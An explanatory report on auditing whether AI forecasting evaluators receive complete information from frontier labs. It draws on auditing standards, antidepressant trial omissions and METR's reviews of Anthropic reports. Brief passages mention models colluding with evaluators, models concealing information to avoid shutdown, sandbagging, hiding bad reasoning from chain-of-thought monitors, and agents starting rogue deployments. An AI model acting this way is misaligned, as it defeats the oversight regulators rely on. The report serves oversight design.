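# Audits of whether AI evaluators have been given complete information

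## What are forecasting evaluators, and why must they see everything relevant?

A forecasting evaluator is an AI model that reads the internal material of a company at the frontier of AI development (a "lab") and estimates the probability of specified events, such as someone using the lab's next model to cause an epidemic. Labs hold most of the evidence about how dangerous their systems are, including code, training records, test results and staff discussions. Regulators see little of this evidence, and usually late. A forecasting evaluator could in principle read all of it as it appears and give regulators probabilities they could act on.

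The evaluator's estimate depends on what it gets to read. A lab might leave out something relevant by mistake, because it read a request narrowly, or because it wanted a lower estimate. A completeness audit looks for such omissions. This differs from checking accuracy, since every document in a package can be genuine and correct while the most important one is missing. Financial auditors, litigators and nuclear inspectors have long faced the same problem.

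### Abaluck's proposal

In June 2026, the economist Jason Abaluck set out a plan for forecasting evaluators in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*. Many existing safety policies tie precautions to capabilities that a model has already shown in tests. Abaluck objects that these capabilities may be a poor proxy for danger, or may show up only after a dangerous change in something nobody measured. A forecast can be made before a model shows these capabilities.

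Under the plan, a government agency or its contractor builds several evaluators on top of frontier models. The evaluators can read, but not change, every frontier lab's code, research notes and training runs. Each one separately forecasts the probability of particular dangers over the next one, three, six and twelve months, assuming the lab's current and planned work goes ahead. A dashboard displays the probabilities over time. If it covers several risks, a rule fixed in advance combines them into one headline figure, perhaps by taking the highest. Labs above a certain size would have to keep auditable records, give the evaluators access, and obtain authorization for training runs and deployments whose forecast risk passes a threshold.

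Crossing the threshold triggers oversight. Abaluck thinks the most natural form is a pause on further frontier development while people conduct an extensive audit. Development resumes once the forecast probability of disaster if it resumes has fallen. Abaluck leaves the exact threshold to separate analysis, but says it seems clear that a more than 10% risk of an extinction event within a year calls for immediate action.

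Abaluck wants several evaluators because a sufficiently capable model might collude with the model evaluating it. The evaluators would therefore have different origins, and the labs would not know which ones were in use. This variety does not protect against omissions, because five evaluators that read the same incomplete record all lack the same information. Their agreement could easily be mistaken for confirmation.

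Each forecast must be as precise as a contract on Polymarket or Kalshi, prediction markets where people bet on events, so that someone can later rule on the outcome. Abaluck's worked example concerns a hypothetical OpenAI model, GPT-7, and an AI-enabled biological disaster.

| What the forecast must fix | Abaluck's example |
|---|---|
| Condition | OpenAI deploys GPT-7 with general API access before June 1, 2028, without enhanced biosecurity safeguards |
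| Outcome and severity | An AI-assisted biological incident that kills at least 1 million people |
| Deadline | June 1, 2029 |
| Scope | Anywhere in the world; human deaths |
| Causal role of the model | Access to GPT-7 is a but-for cause or a substantial contributing factor |

Without the last row, a pandemic that GPT-7 played no part in causing might count. Without the safeguards in the first row (refusal training, screening of customers who ask high-risk biology questions, tiered access), the same probability could apply to two quite different releases. The specification also roughly indicates what the evaluator needs to read, much of which is held inside the lab. To judge whether the condition is likely to hold, the evaluator needs to know the release plans and the state of the safeguards. To judge the model's causal role, it needs results from tests of how far the model helps people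 do biology they could not otherwise do.

Disasters on this scale are too rare to test a forecaster, so Abaluck would apply the same template to more frequent events, such as model release dates and benchmark scores. A series of wrong forecasts about those events might also be a sign that the forecaster hadn't been given everything relevant.

Abaluck warns that labs, or autonomous models inside them, might hide information to avoid a shutdown, and proposes escalating penalties for wilful concealment and regular audits that "should verify the completeness of the information fed to evaluators". Abaluck gives no further detail on how to conduct those audits, including who would do them, what they would compare the lab's material with, or how small an omission they would need to catch. Web and news searches in early December 2026 found no later version of the proposal, published reply or pilot.

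### How well AI models forecast

Abaluck's figures on forecasting skill date from June 2026 and draw on ForecastBench, an ongoing contest that scores AI models' and people's predictions of real future events. At that time, the best language models looked comparable to the median member of the public but still fell short of superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate prediction.

That picture was soon out of date. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top-ranked system, from Cassi AI, searches for current information and combines the forecasts of several models. It also ranked above the superforecaster median on questions from prediction platforms. Those questions often concern one-off events,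 where looking up a data series helps less.

The human baseline is the weak point of this comparison. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has extrapolated from them since. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, a reply from a firm that sells superforecasters' services, objects that this compares improving AI systems with a fixed baseline. The institute concedes that the extrapolation grows less reliable with time. It planned a new superforecaster round for fall 2026, but no results had appeared by early December.

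A live contest avoids the problem. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, December 1, 2026) reports a match between ten professional forecasters from Metaculus and a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie (p = 0.935). Their lead had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, had argued a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions, but by August considered them close. (De Neufville now works with an AI forecasting company.) The best bots and the best human forecasters therefore seem roughly equal on ordinary questions.

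The questions in Abaluck's plan are less ordinary because they are conditional and concern very rare events, and many of them depend on AI progress. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), drawing on conversations with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute, reported that about a year earlier the institute had found models significantly worse at conditional questions than at plain ones. The staff expected gradual improvement but still rated the models below top superforecasters on conditional questions. AI progress has been even harder to forecast, for both people and models. In the summer of 2026, leading forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year, and AI did solve one.

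Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, tested rare and conditional questions in simulations. A simulated city or a civilization strategy game can be run 1,000 times from the same starting point, so the share of runs in which an event occurs closely estimates its true probability. In the city simulation, all 24 models overestimated rare events. The true probabilities averaged 1.5%, while the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%, with more capable models overestimating less. In the strategy game, the researchers revealed one new fact and asked the same question again. When the fact should have changed the forecast appreciably, the models moved it in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time, but often by the wrong amount. These results may not carry over to a lab, which is very different from a simulated city, and the researchers mostly ran the models at their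 lowest reasoning settings. If the upward bias does carry over, a tripwire set to trigger at a forecast of a few percent would go off constantly.

None of these contests gave forecasters a lab's private files. Abaluck expects inside information to be the evaluators' great advantage, but lists it among the things that still need validation.

### What one missing test result does

Suppose an evaluator has read everything the lab supplied and puts the probability of a danger at 2%. The lab has also run a test whose result it did not supply, and that result is ten times likelier if the danger is real than if it is not. Bayes' rule gives the forecast the evaluator should have reached. It is simplest in odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

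$$\text{odds before} = \frac{0.02}{0.98} = \frac{1}{49}$$

$$\text{odds after} = 10 \times \frac{1}{49} = \frac{10}{49}$$

$$\text{probability after} = \frac{10}{10 + 49} \approx 17\%$$

The same calculation can be done with whole cases. Imagine 1,000 labs in this position, where the danger is real in 20 and not in the other 980. Suppose the alarming result turns up in half of the dangerous cases and 5% of the safe ones. Then 10 dangerous labs and 49 safe ones have an alarming result, so 10 of those 59 labs, or about 17%, are dangerous.

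With a threshold of 10%, this one omission makes the difference between a pause and no action. An auditor would call it a material omission, meaning that including the missing information could change the forecast or the decision that rests on it. A result about five and a half times as likely if there is danger as if there is not would have been enough to reach the threshold.

Withholding an alarming test result can even leave the regulator with a lower forecast than if the test had never existed. This happens when the evaluator assumes that the lab ran the test and found nothing alarming. On the numbers above, its forecast should then fall to about 1.1%. The forecast can also end up too high if a lab carelessly leaves out a reassuring result.

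A factor of ten is a large effect for one test. For a real comparison, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a survey of 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists about a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks relevant to reconstructing a virus. Of the novices with access to language models, 5.2% completed all three core tasks, against 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference well within chance. After learning this, the forecasters lowered their median probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also considered a hypothetical repeat in which 25% of the group with language models succeeded and 5% of the others. Their median for that case was 0.7%, which is a little more than double the odds at the original 0.3%. The same multiplier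 would take a 2% forecast to about 4.6%, well short of 17%. But multipliers compound, so three independent missing results of that strength would together shift the forecast more than the single result in the example.

The survey also suggests that forecasters cannot make up for a missing test result by guessing it. Before the trial's results came out, the median forecaster expected 27% of the group with language models to succeed and the median virologist expected 40%, but about 5% did.

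### What the lab sends and what the evaluator can retrieve

Abaluck describes the evaluators' access in two ways that are not quite consistent. They have read-only access to the labs' code, training runs and notes, which suggests that they search for information themselves. But Abaluck would also run them in secure environments with no outbound network access, because an evaluator built on one company's model could expose a rival's secrets. In those environments, data "is sent to the evaluators", and they output only probabilities and sealed explanations for the regulator.

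If the lab sends the data, its staff decide what to include, and one person can leave out a draft report because they think it is too preliminary. If the evaluator retrieves the data, it chooses what to search for and open. Anyone who wanted to hide the draft would have to move it, delete it, or never put it on the connected systems, without knowing what the evaluator would look for.

Research on forecasting agents has faced a similar choice. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, criticize earlier tests that confined models to a fixed set of documents, because the models could not reach relevant material that the designers had not collected. Their own test lets models search a large archive and the web for material published before a cut-off date. Searching improved the accuracy of all eight models they tried, and it brought the leading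 ones level with the market consensus on 54 questions that also appeared on Polymarket. The baseline was a model with no documents, so the gain is evidence for reading more but little evidence about who should choose the documents. The test's design is more relevant here, because the models chose their own searches but the researchers' software filtered the results. When the models searched only the web, the software withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages to keep later news from leaking in.

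Read-only access to a lab would leave the lab with a similar power, because the lab would still control which files the evaluator can open. Someone at the lab has to connect the code repository, experiment records, shared documents and staff chat, and give the evaluator an account with permission to open them. The lab also decides whether to include a second cloud account or a contractor's server, and how long to keep old messages. From its access alone, the evaluator cannot tell whether a system was left unconnected or does not exist. Even access to every system would miss a call in which two researchers discuss an alarming result and write nothing down.

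Retrieval is still better than submission, because the lab chooses which systems to open rather than which documents to hand over, and there are far fewer systems for an auditor to check. The secure environment removes part of this advantage. If the evaluator can work only on copies that the lab has loaded, the lab again chooses what the evaluator sees. And if the evaluator may output only probabilities and sealed records, it cannot ask the lab for an appendix that a memo mentions. It can note the gap in the sealed record, but someone at the regulator then has to read the record and ask the lab.

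## What counts as complete information, and why is it hard to prove?

Before an auditor can look for gaps, the regulator and the lab need to agree on what the evaluator should receive, because no lab could supply "everything relevant to risk" and no auditor could check that it had. A package is therefore complete if it contains every relevant record of the agreed types, from the agreed parts of the company, for the agreed dates.

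### Writing a request that an auditor can check

Suppose a regulator wants a forecast, like the one in Abaluck's example, of whether a biological disaster will follow the release of GPT-7. The regulator asks the lab for everything from January 1 to March 31, 2028 that bears on the model's biological risk, and specifically names model checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), failed evaluations, incident reports, internal messages and planned training runs. The lab could answer in good faith and still leave out a lot.

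"Failed evaluations" is the most ambiguous of the five. If a test measures whether a model can help someone grow a virus, the model fails when it can't help, which is reassuring. A safety manager might take the phrase to mean tests where the model exceeded the lab's risk limit, and an engineer might take it to mean tests that crashed halfway. The regulator would do better to ask for every evaluation that anyone started, whatever the result.

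The other types need similar decisions. For each one, the auditor also needs a list of what should exist, drawn from a source other than the lab's package.

| Type of record | What the request should settle | Possible source of an independent list |
|---|---|---|
| Model checkpoints | Whether abandoned runs and specialized variants count | Storage records |
| Evaluations | Whether unfinished tests and contractors' tests count | Job records from the lab's computers; contractors' invoices |
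| Incident reports | How serious an incident must be; whether near misses count | Automatic alerts; customer complaints |
| Internal messages | Which staff, channels and search terms | Staff directory; the messaging provider's list of accounts |
| Planned training runs | How firm a plan must be | Budget approvals; bookings of computing power |

Whether a request captures a record can also depend on which date it uses. If researchers ran a test in December and wrote it up in January, a request for January's records will include the write-up only if it goes by the date of the document. Some records also disappear before anyone requests them, as when a messaging system deletes old conversations. Under IAASA's *ISA 500* (2023), the Irish edition of the international standard on audit evidence, financial auditors may need to ask a client to keep such records or else carry out their tests while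 the records still exist. A regulator would likewise have to tell the lab what to keep well before the audit.

Planned training runs are a special case because a plan is an intention, and documents may reveal little about how serious the lab is. IAASA advises auditors assessing management's intentions to consider whether management has carried out its stated plans in the past, what reasons it gives for the current ones, and whether it is able to carry them out. At a lab, an auditor could compare last year's plans with the runs that followed, and check whether the lab has booked about as much computing power as its disclosed plans require, or far more.

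### When a missing record is material

A missing record is certainly material if it would carry the forecast over the threshold for action. How strong it has to be depends on where the forecast already stands. Let *p* be the current forecast and *t* the threshold. The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio: how many times likelier the evidence is if the danger is real than if it is not. A missing record would bring the forecast up to the threshold if its likelihood ratio is at least

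$$K = \frac{t/(1-t)}{p/(1-p)}$$

With the threshold at 10%, the required strength depends heavily on the current forecast:

| Current forecast | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 10% |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 22 |
| 2% | 5.4 |
| 5% | 2.1 |
| 8% | 1.3 |

The same test result could therefore make no difference to the decision in January but trigger a pause in March, if other evidence has raised the forecast in the meantime. Small omissions can also be material together. Two independent missing results, each with a likelihood ratio of 2.5, would raise a 2% forecast to about 11%, though neither would reach the threshold alone. Financial auditors also have to consider whether misstatements could matter "individually or in combination" under *AS 1105*, the audit evidence standard of the PCAOB, which oversees audits of US listed companies.

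A request to the lab should name types of record rather than ask for "material" records. The employee who decides whether to include a test result does not know the current forecast or what else the evaluator has read, so they cannot tell whether the result is material. The auditor can use materiality afterwards to judge how serious a gap is.

### Who decides what is relevant

Someone still has to decide whether a particular message bears on biological risk. By default, the lab's staff do this. They hold the records and understand them best, but they also have the most to lose from a high forecast. This can distort the package even if everyone is honest, because a researcher who thinks an alarming result was a fluke may sincerely consider it irrelevant.

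Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers usually give outside assessors access to private information through one-off contracts, and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own criteria and be able to change the scope when something unexpected comes up.

When financial auditors rely on information that a company produced, the PCAOB requires them to test its accuracy and completeness, or to test the company's controls over both. If the company passes on electronic information from an outside source, auditors must also consider whether the company changed it. Similarly, if an AI lab forwards a biosecurity contractor's report on its model, an auditor could ask the contractor for the original.

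For most types of record, the lab could supply everything and let the evaluator decide what matters. This is more practical than it would once have been, because an AI model can read far more than a team of human inspectors. Internal messages are harder, since most have nothing to do with risk and many are personal. Some filtering is unavoidable, but the auditor can choose the search terms and read a sample of the messages those terms exclude.

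### The direction of testing

Company accounts contain implicit claims, which auditors call assertions. The PCAOB distinguishes the existence assertion, that the assets, debts and transactions in the accounts are real, from the completeness assertion, that the accounts include everything they should. Auditors test the two in opposite directions. Under the FRC's *ISA (UK) 330* (2017), the British edition of the international standard on how auditors respond to risk, an auditor may test existence by selecting items from the accounts and looking for supporting evidence. To test completeness, the auditor may select items that should be in the accounts and check whether they are.

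The direction of the test matters when an auditor is looking for unrecorded debts. A company might leave debts out of its accounts to look healthier. An auditor could check every recorded debt, find them all correct and learn nothing about the missing ones. IAASA calls this test irrelevant when the concern is that debts are understated. The useful evidence is payments made after the period ended, unpaid invoices, suppliers' own statements, and records of deliveries that match no invoice.

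Suppose a lab supplies 40 evaluation reports. The auditor compares each with the raw output of the test and finds that all 40 are genuine. The result would be the same if the lab had run 43 tests and left out the three worst. To find those three, the auditor needs a list of tests from another source, such as the software that assigns jobs to the lab's computers, and has to check whether each test on the list has a report. The first check is still worth doing because it can reveal a forged or altered report, which the second might miss.

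Some lists are more independent than others. A list that the lab's staff compile for the audit may repeat the omissions in the package. A job record that software created automatically for another purpose is better, and a supplier's own records are usually better still. But an independent source may be unreliable if it is not knowledgeable, as IAASA notes. A cloud company, for example, may know how much computing power a lab used but not whether a particular job was a safety test.

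Auditors can also ask outsiders. FRC gives the example of asking a customer to confirm that there is no "side agreement" that changes the terms of a sale. An auditor of a lab could ask a testing contractor whether it delivered any reports besides the four in the package. The reliability of the answer depends on the contractor's care and independence, and a contractor that gets most of its income from the lab might be reluctant to say much.

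Even experienced auditors often struggle with completeness. ACCA, a professional body for accountants, described it as a common and still significant issue in its reviews of audits. In August 2026, the IAASB, which writes the international auditing standards, proposed revising its standards on audit evidence and responses to risk (IAASB, 2026). The final versions are due in the fourth quarter of 2027, according to the IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026).

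### What missing trials did to the evidence on antidepressants

Medical researchers have measured how much omission can distort an estimate. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the trials published in journals with the trials on file at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Drug companies must register with the FDA every trial they intend to use in an application to sell a drug. They specify their methods in advance and later submit the results, including raw data.

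The FDA's files gave the researchers an independent list of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, covering 12,564 patients. They searched for a publication matching each trial and, if they found none, contacted the manufacturer, eventually by certified letter with a deadline. They found no publication for 23 of the trials, or 31%.

| FDA's view of the trial | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive, against the FDA's view | Not published |
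|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Someone who read only the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials were positive, but the FDA's figure was 51%. The drugs also looked stronger than they were. Their average advantage over a placebo, measured in standard deviations so that trials with different rating scales could be combined, was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data, an inflation of 32%. Each drug did still beat the placebo, but the inflation for individual drugs ranged from 11% to 69%.

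The missing trials caused only part of this. In the FDA's own data, the published trials had an average effect of 0.37 and the unpublished ones 0.15. Leaving out the unpublished trials moves the estimate from 0.31 to 0.37, which accounts for roughly 60% of the total inflation. The rest came from the published papers themselves. Eleven of them presented a favourable result as the main one even though the outcome chosen in advance showed no significant benefit, and nine of those eleven did not report that outcome. An auditor who only counted reports would miss the equivalent at a lab, which would be an evaluation report that is in the package but lacks its most alarming result.

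The researchers found the 23 missing trials because they started from the FDA's list. If they had started from the 51 published trials and checked each against the FDA's files, they could have caught the 11 misleading papers but none of the missing trials. They also couldn't have relied on statistical tests of the published results. Many exist, but Turner and colleagues knew of none that could reliably detect selective reporting or rule it out.

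*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) later found the same problem on a smaller scale in 30 trials of four newer drugs. Of the FDA's seven trials of one drug, vilazodone, journals published the two positive ones but none of the five negative ones. Across all four drugs, though, reporting had improved. The share of negative trials that journals reported in agreement with the FDA rose from 11% for the older drugs to 47%, and the inflation of the average effect fell from 0.10 to 0.05. In between, new rules had required companies to register trials publicly and report their results. The rules may well have helped, but a before-and-after comparison of so few drugs cannot establish that.

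Even the FDA's files were incomplete. *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits*, another analysis based on them, lacked average improvement figures for nine trials that had found no significant benefit, because the FDA's public disclosure left them out. A manufacturer's website supplied the figures for four of these trials. The files also did not cover trials that companies ran after the FDA approved a drug.

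The 32% figure is specific to antidepressants and is a poor guide to how far omissions would shift a forecast about AI, but the method transfers better. A lab could keep a register in which staff enter each test of dangerous capabilities before they run it, along with the result they will treat as the main one. An auditor could then check whether the package includes every entry. Staff would find it much harder to dismiss a test as irrelevant after seeing how it came out.

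### Why successful checks cannot prove completeness

An auditor can prove an omission by finding one relevant document that the lab did not supply. Proving that nothing is missing is harder because the auditor must account for every relevant document, including those they have never heard of.

The package is complete if it contains every relevant record. Suppose an auditor checks it against an independent list and finds every item. This shows that the package is at least as complete as the list, but it proves that the package is complete only if the list includes every relevant record. The auditor can test the list against a second one, but would then have to show that the second list is complete.

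An auditor can check completeness if the category is narrow enough. If software numbers every incident report automatically and the package contains numbers 1 to 212 with no gaps, the auditor can be confident that no report up to number 212 is missing. But someone may have dealt with an incident by phone and never filed a report.

IFAC's *International Standard on Auditing 200*, which sets out the aims of a financial audit, accepts this limit. Managers may fail to provide relevant information, deliberately or not, so the auditor "cannot be certain of the completeness of information" even after taking steps to obtain it all. People may also collude to forge documents, and auditors have no legal power to search. A government auditor of AI labs could have that power, which would help, but searches can miss things too. IFAC considers some matters especially hard to audit, including fraud by senior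 managers and the completeness of a company's dealings with related parties, such as other businesses its owners control. A lab whose owners trained a model through a second company would present both problems.

A check that finds no omission should still raise confidence in the package, by an amount that depends on how likely the check was to find an omission if there was one. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI labs. At the highest, auditors could rule out materially significant deception by the lab. They think the top two levels are not yet feasible. If financial auditing is any guide, "rule out" will have to mean making such deception very unlikely.

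### Four ways to miss something

An auditor may have no reason to look for a record that exists. For example, a researcher might try a few virology questions on a new checkpoint, save the answers in a personal folder and tell nobody. If the test is not on the auditor's list, every check will pass despite the missing record. Additional lists from unrelated sources make such an omission less likely, because a test that leaves no trace in one system may leave one in another.

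An evaluator may receive every existing record and still lack information it needs, because nobody tested the model for biological risk, for example, or because two managers settled the matter in conversation. Financial auditors also encounter activities that leave no documents, and FRC suggests that they combine questions with other methods, such as watching people do the work. A regulator can go further and require labs to create certain records, as Abaluck's proposal does in general terms. The requirement would need to be specific, because staff have a reason to write less if they know that a regulator's evaluator will read everything they write.

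The lab may also have records in systems it has not declared, and checks of the declared systems would miss them. To learn of an undeclared system, the auditor needs evidence from elsewhere, such as a payment to an unfamiliar cloud company.

In a dispute over relevance, by contrast, the auditor has already found the record. For example, the lab might have run a virology test on an earlier model that shares most of its training data with GPT-7. The auditor thinks the evaluator should have received the result, but the lab replies that the request concerned GPT-7. The two sides agree on the facts, so further searching would not help. They need a clearer definition of relevance, or someone with the authority to decide.

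### Why intent is harder to show

Abaluck proposes penalties for wilful concealment that include criminal liability, but finding an omission does not prove that it was wilful. An auditor would also have to show that someone at the lab knew the record existed, understood that the request covered it and decided not to supply it. The best evidence of that decision would probably be a private message or a conversation, which the person who hid the record would also have reason to conceal.

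The antidepressant study shows that a pattern of omissions may not reveal its cause. Journals reported 37 of the 38 positive trials as positive, but only 3 of the other 36 in line with the FDA's view. This was very unlikely to be chance, yet Turner and colleagues could not tell whether researchers and companies had failed to submit their negative results, journals had rejected them, or both. A lab's omissions would not involve a journal, but they could still be innocent. A team under pressure might write up its striking successes first and never get to the rest.

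An audit should be able to report a material omission without deciding whether anyone intended it, because the evaluator's forecast is wrong by the same amount either way.

### What a lab may lawfully withhold

Some relevant material may be legally protected or too sensitive to hand over in the ordinary way. A description of how a lab trains its models is a trade secret that competitors would value. Legal privilege protects the lab's confidential communications with its lawyers when the lab is seeking legal advice. An incident report may contain a customer's name, medical details or private conversations.

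These interests rarely justify withholding everything. For trade secrets, Brundage and colleagues suggest showing sensitive documents to a few members of the audit team at the lab's offices, under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system summarize material that the lab cannot share directly. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that attorney-client privilege protects communications with a lawyer but not the underlying facts. A lab could therefore withhold an email asking its lawyer about an alarming test, but emailing the result to the lawyer would not make the result privileged. A lab can often remove personal details from a report without making it less useful.

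Where a lab does withhold something, it can supply an itemized list of what it withheld and why. Litigation offers a model. Under Rule 26 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a party that withholds a document as privileged must say so and describe it well enough for the other side to assess the claim, without revealing the protected content. Turner and colleagues wanted something similar in medicine: a convincing public reason whenever a company fails to publish a trial. For the GPT-7 request, part of such a list might look like this:

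| Item | Reason for withholding | What the evaluator receives instead |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods for GPT-7, March 2, 60 pages | Trade secret | Full text, readable only in a secure environment |
| Email from the head of safety to a company lawyer, February 9, on reporting duties after a test | Legal privilege | The test result |
| Report on a customer's questions about toxins, January 21 | Personal data | The report without the customer's name and account details |

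The lab writes this list, so the list can also have omissions. An auditor can check it the same way as the package. In the earlier example, job records show 43 tests and the package contains 40 reports. If the list of withheld items accounts for two of the three missing tests, the auditor has two claims to assess and one test the lab has not explained.

The evaluator should also see the list, so that it does not mistake a withheld result for a reassuring one. A lab that lawfully withholds a document has done nothing wrong, but the forecast still lacks whatever the document would have added.

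## What have outside reviewers of AI labs been able to confirm?

The closest thing to a completeness audit in AI so far is the outside review, in which a lab shows confidential material to an independent group that then publishes its opinion. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, has done several of these reviews. It takes no payment for such work, as its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains, though labs let it use their models for free. Labs take part voluntarily, so METR can ask for a record but cannot force a lab to produce it.

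### Anthropic's sabotage report

In 2025, Anthropic argued in a report that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR worked on its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) for about ten weeks and agreed that the risk was very low.

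Anthropic gave METR material that the public did not see: the unredacted report, a draft critique by the company's stress-testing team, sample data from earlier tests of the models' behaviour, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 had not crossed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds. Anthropic also allowed METR to talk to Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, which had tested an early version of Opus 4. This was useful because Apollo could describe results that Anthropic had not selected.

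METR compared both versions of the report and confirmed that the public one marked each redaction where it occurred. It judged the redactions justified on balance. Most of them covered details that competitors would value, such as how Anthropic filters training data. The only redacted information that affected METR's assessment was an estimate of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, adjusted for better algorithms, and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4.

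### Ten written assurances

Near the start of the review, METR asked Anthropic for written assurances, which are formal statements by a lab that certain facts are true. METR's "assurance checklist" set out ten assumptions that its assessment would depend on. For each one, Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm the assumption and briefly explain its answer. Four of them bear directly on omissions:

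- Nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a relevant capability.
- Nobody had seen the model underperform on purpose at any stage of training, and Anthropic had run monitoring that should have caught this.
- The model had no known capabilities that depended on tools or settings METR lacked.
- Anthropic knew of nothing else, beyond what it had shared, that researchers would consider essential for judging how dangerous the model's autonomous capabilities could be.

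The last of these is close to an assurance of completeness. But it covers only what is known, and no manager at a large company knows everything that its employees know, so the one who signs it can be honest but wrong. Such an assurance is still useful because someone has to ask around before signing it, and if it turns out to be false, the lab cannot say that it misunderstood a vague request.

Anthropic completed the checklist, but METR could not publish the answers. Readers can see what METR asked, but they learn almost nothing about which assumptions Anthropic confirmed.

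The precedent was METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, which used a similar checklist. In that case the public did not even get the full questions. METR's Lucas Sato told a reader on the forum LessWrong that the redactions included some of the checklist's wording and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and that none of them had affected METR's conclusions.

### Checking the answers

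METR followed up on five topics. These included how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of the automated monitors that watch its models, what it had done about a "deceptive AI" persona that early versions of the model had displayed, how it had calculated the growth in computing power between models, and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents behind it.

The most useful result of the review concerned the chain of thought, the reasoning that models like Opus 4 write out before they answer. People can read it to look for bad intentions, but this works less well if training has punished the model for reasoning that looks bad, because the model may learn to hide such reasoning instead of abandoning it. Anthropic first said that its training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found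 evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

The mistake appears to have been an honest one, caused by miscommunication inside Anthropic. It was relevant to the risk because METR cited this training pressure in one of its most serious remaining criticisms, that Opus 4 might pursue bad goals without ever writing about them. Anthropic found the error when a question from METR prompted it to check; METR did not discover it in Anthropic's records. A lab that wanted to hide the training pressure could have repeated its first answer.

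METR also tried to check the answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers with relevant knowledge, and METR could privately contact volunteers and other staff. By the time it published, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account showed no substantial inconsistencies with the checklist. This is reassuring about what that employee would have known, but one person can have seen only a small part of the work behind ten assumptions.

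METR had also asked Anthropic to let its staff read the completed checklist, so that anyone who knew an answer to be false could object. This safeguard can interfere with the interviews, because once all staff can read the answers, it is harder to find an employee who hasn't. An auditor should therefore do the interviews first.

The evidence behind Anthropic's statements therefore varied a great deal:

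| Anthropic's statement | What METR had to go on | How far METR could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| The public report marks all its redactions | Both versions of the report | Confirmed by comparison |
| The monitors are accurate | Evidence that Anthropic supplied | METR read the evidence but ran no test of its own |
| Training put negligible pressure on the chain of thought | Anthropic's answer, then its further investigation | Anthropic corrected the answer |
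| Computing power grew by the stated amount | Anthropic's description of its method | METR could not directly verify the figures |
| No employee had reported a breach of safety policy related to sabotage | Anthropic's word | Taken on trust |
| Anthropic had shared everything essential | Anthropic's answer and one interview | Mostly taken on trust |

METR considered testing the monitors on examples of bad behaviour by AI models that it had collected itself. It decided against this after consulting Anthropic's researchers, because the examples were not much like the behaviour the monitors were meant to detect.

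### What "reasonably complete" meant

METR called the evidence in Anthropic's report "reasonably complete", meaning that there were few areas where a small amount of extra information or investigation from Anthropic could have significantly changed METR's opinion of the conclusions. METR was judging whether the argument had obvious holes. An auditor looking for omissions would need to check whether Anthropic held relevant records that the argument never mentioned, and METR could not do this because it had no independent list of those records.

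METR raised 17 minor and 6 significant issues in an earlier draft of the review, and 9 minor and 3 significant issues in the final one. Anthropic had fixed more than the difference of 11, because some of the final issues were new. METR defines a significant issue as one that creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim without affecting the main conclusion. It found no critical issues, which are those likely to change that conclusion.

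Ten of the 12 final issues were about Anthropic's reasoning, and only two were about missing information. METR noticed both gaps because the report made a claim without the support it needed. For instance, Anthropic wrote that deliberate underperformance would be difficult after the training it had given Opus 4, but did not describe the training. A reviewer can find this kind of gap by reading the report closely, but can't find a test that nobody wrote about that way.

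METR also recommended that Anthropic put more effort into collecting incidents and sharing them with reviewers. Anthropic had argued in places that it had found no concerning incidents of a certain kind, but this is weak evidence unless someone was looking for them.

Outside reviewers did not always agree with the lab. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed what another Anthropic report said about the risks of automating AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One reason was that a staff survey had too small a sample and its questions were not detailed enough. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) adds that the report had no specific redactions for METR to comment on, but relied heavily on non-public evidence, only some of which METR had seen through other projects.

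### Four labs in one review

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, assessed whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one but could not make it hard to shut down.

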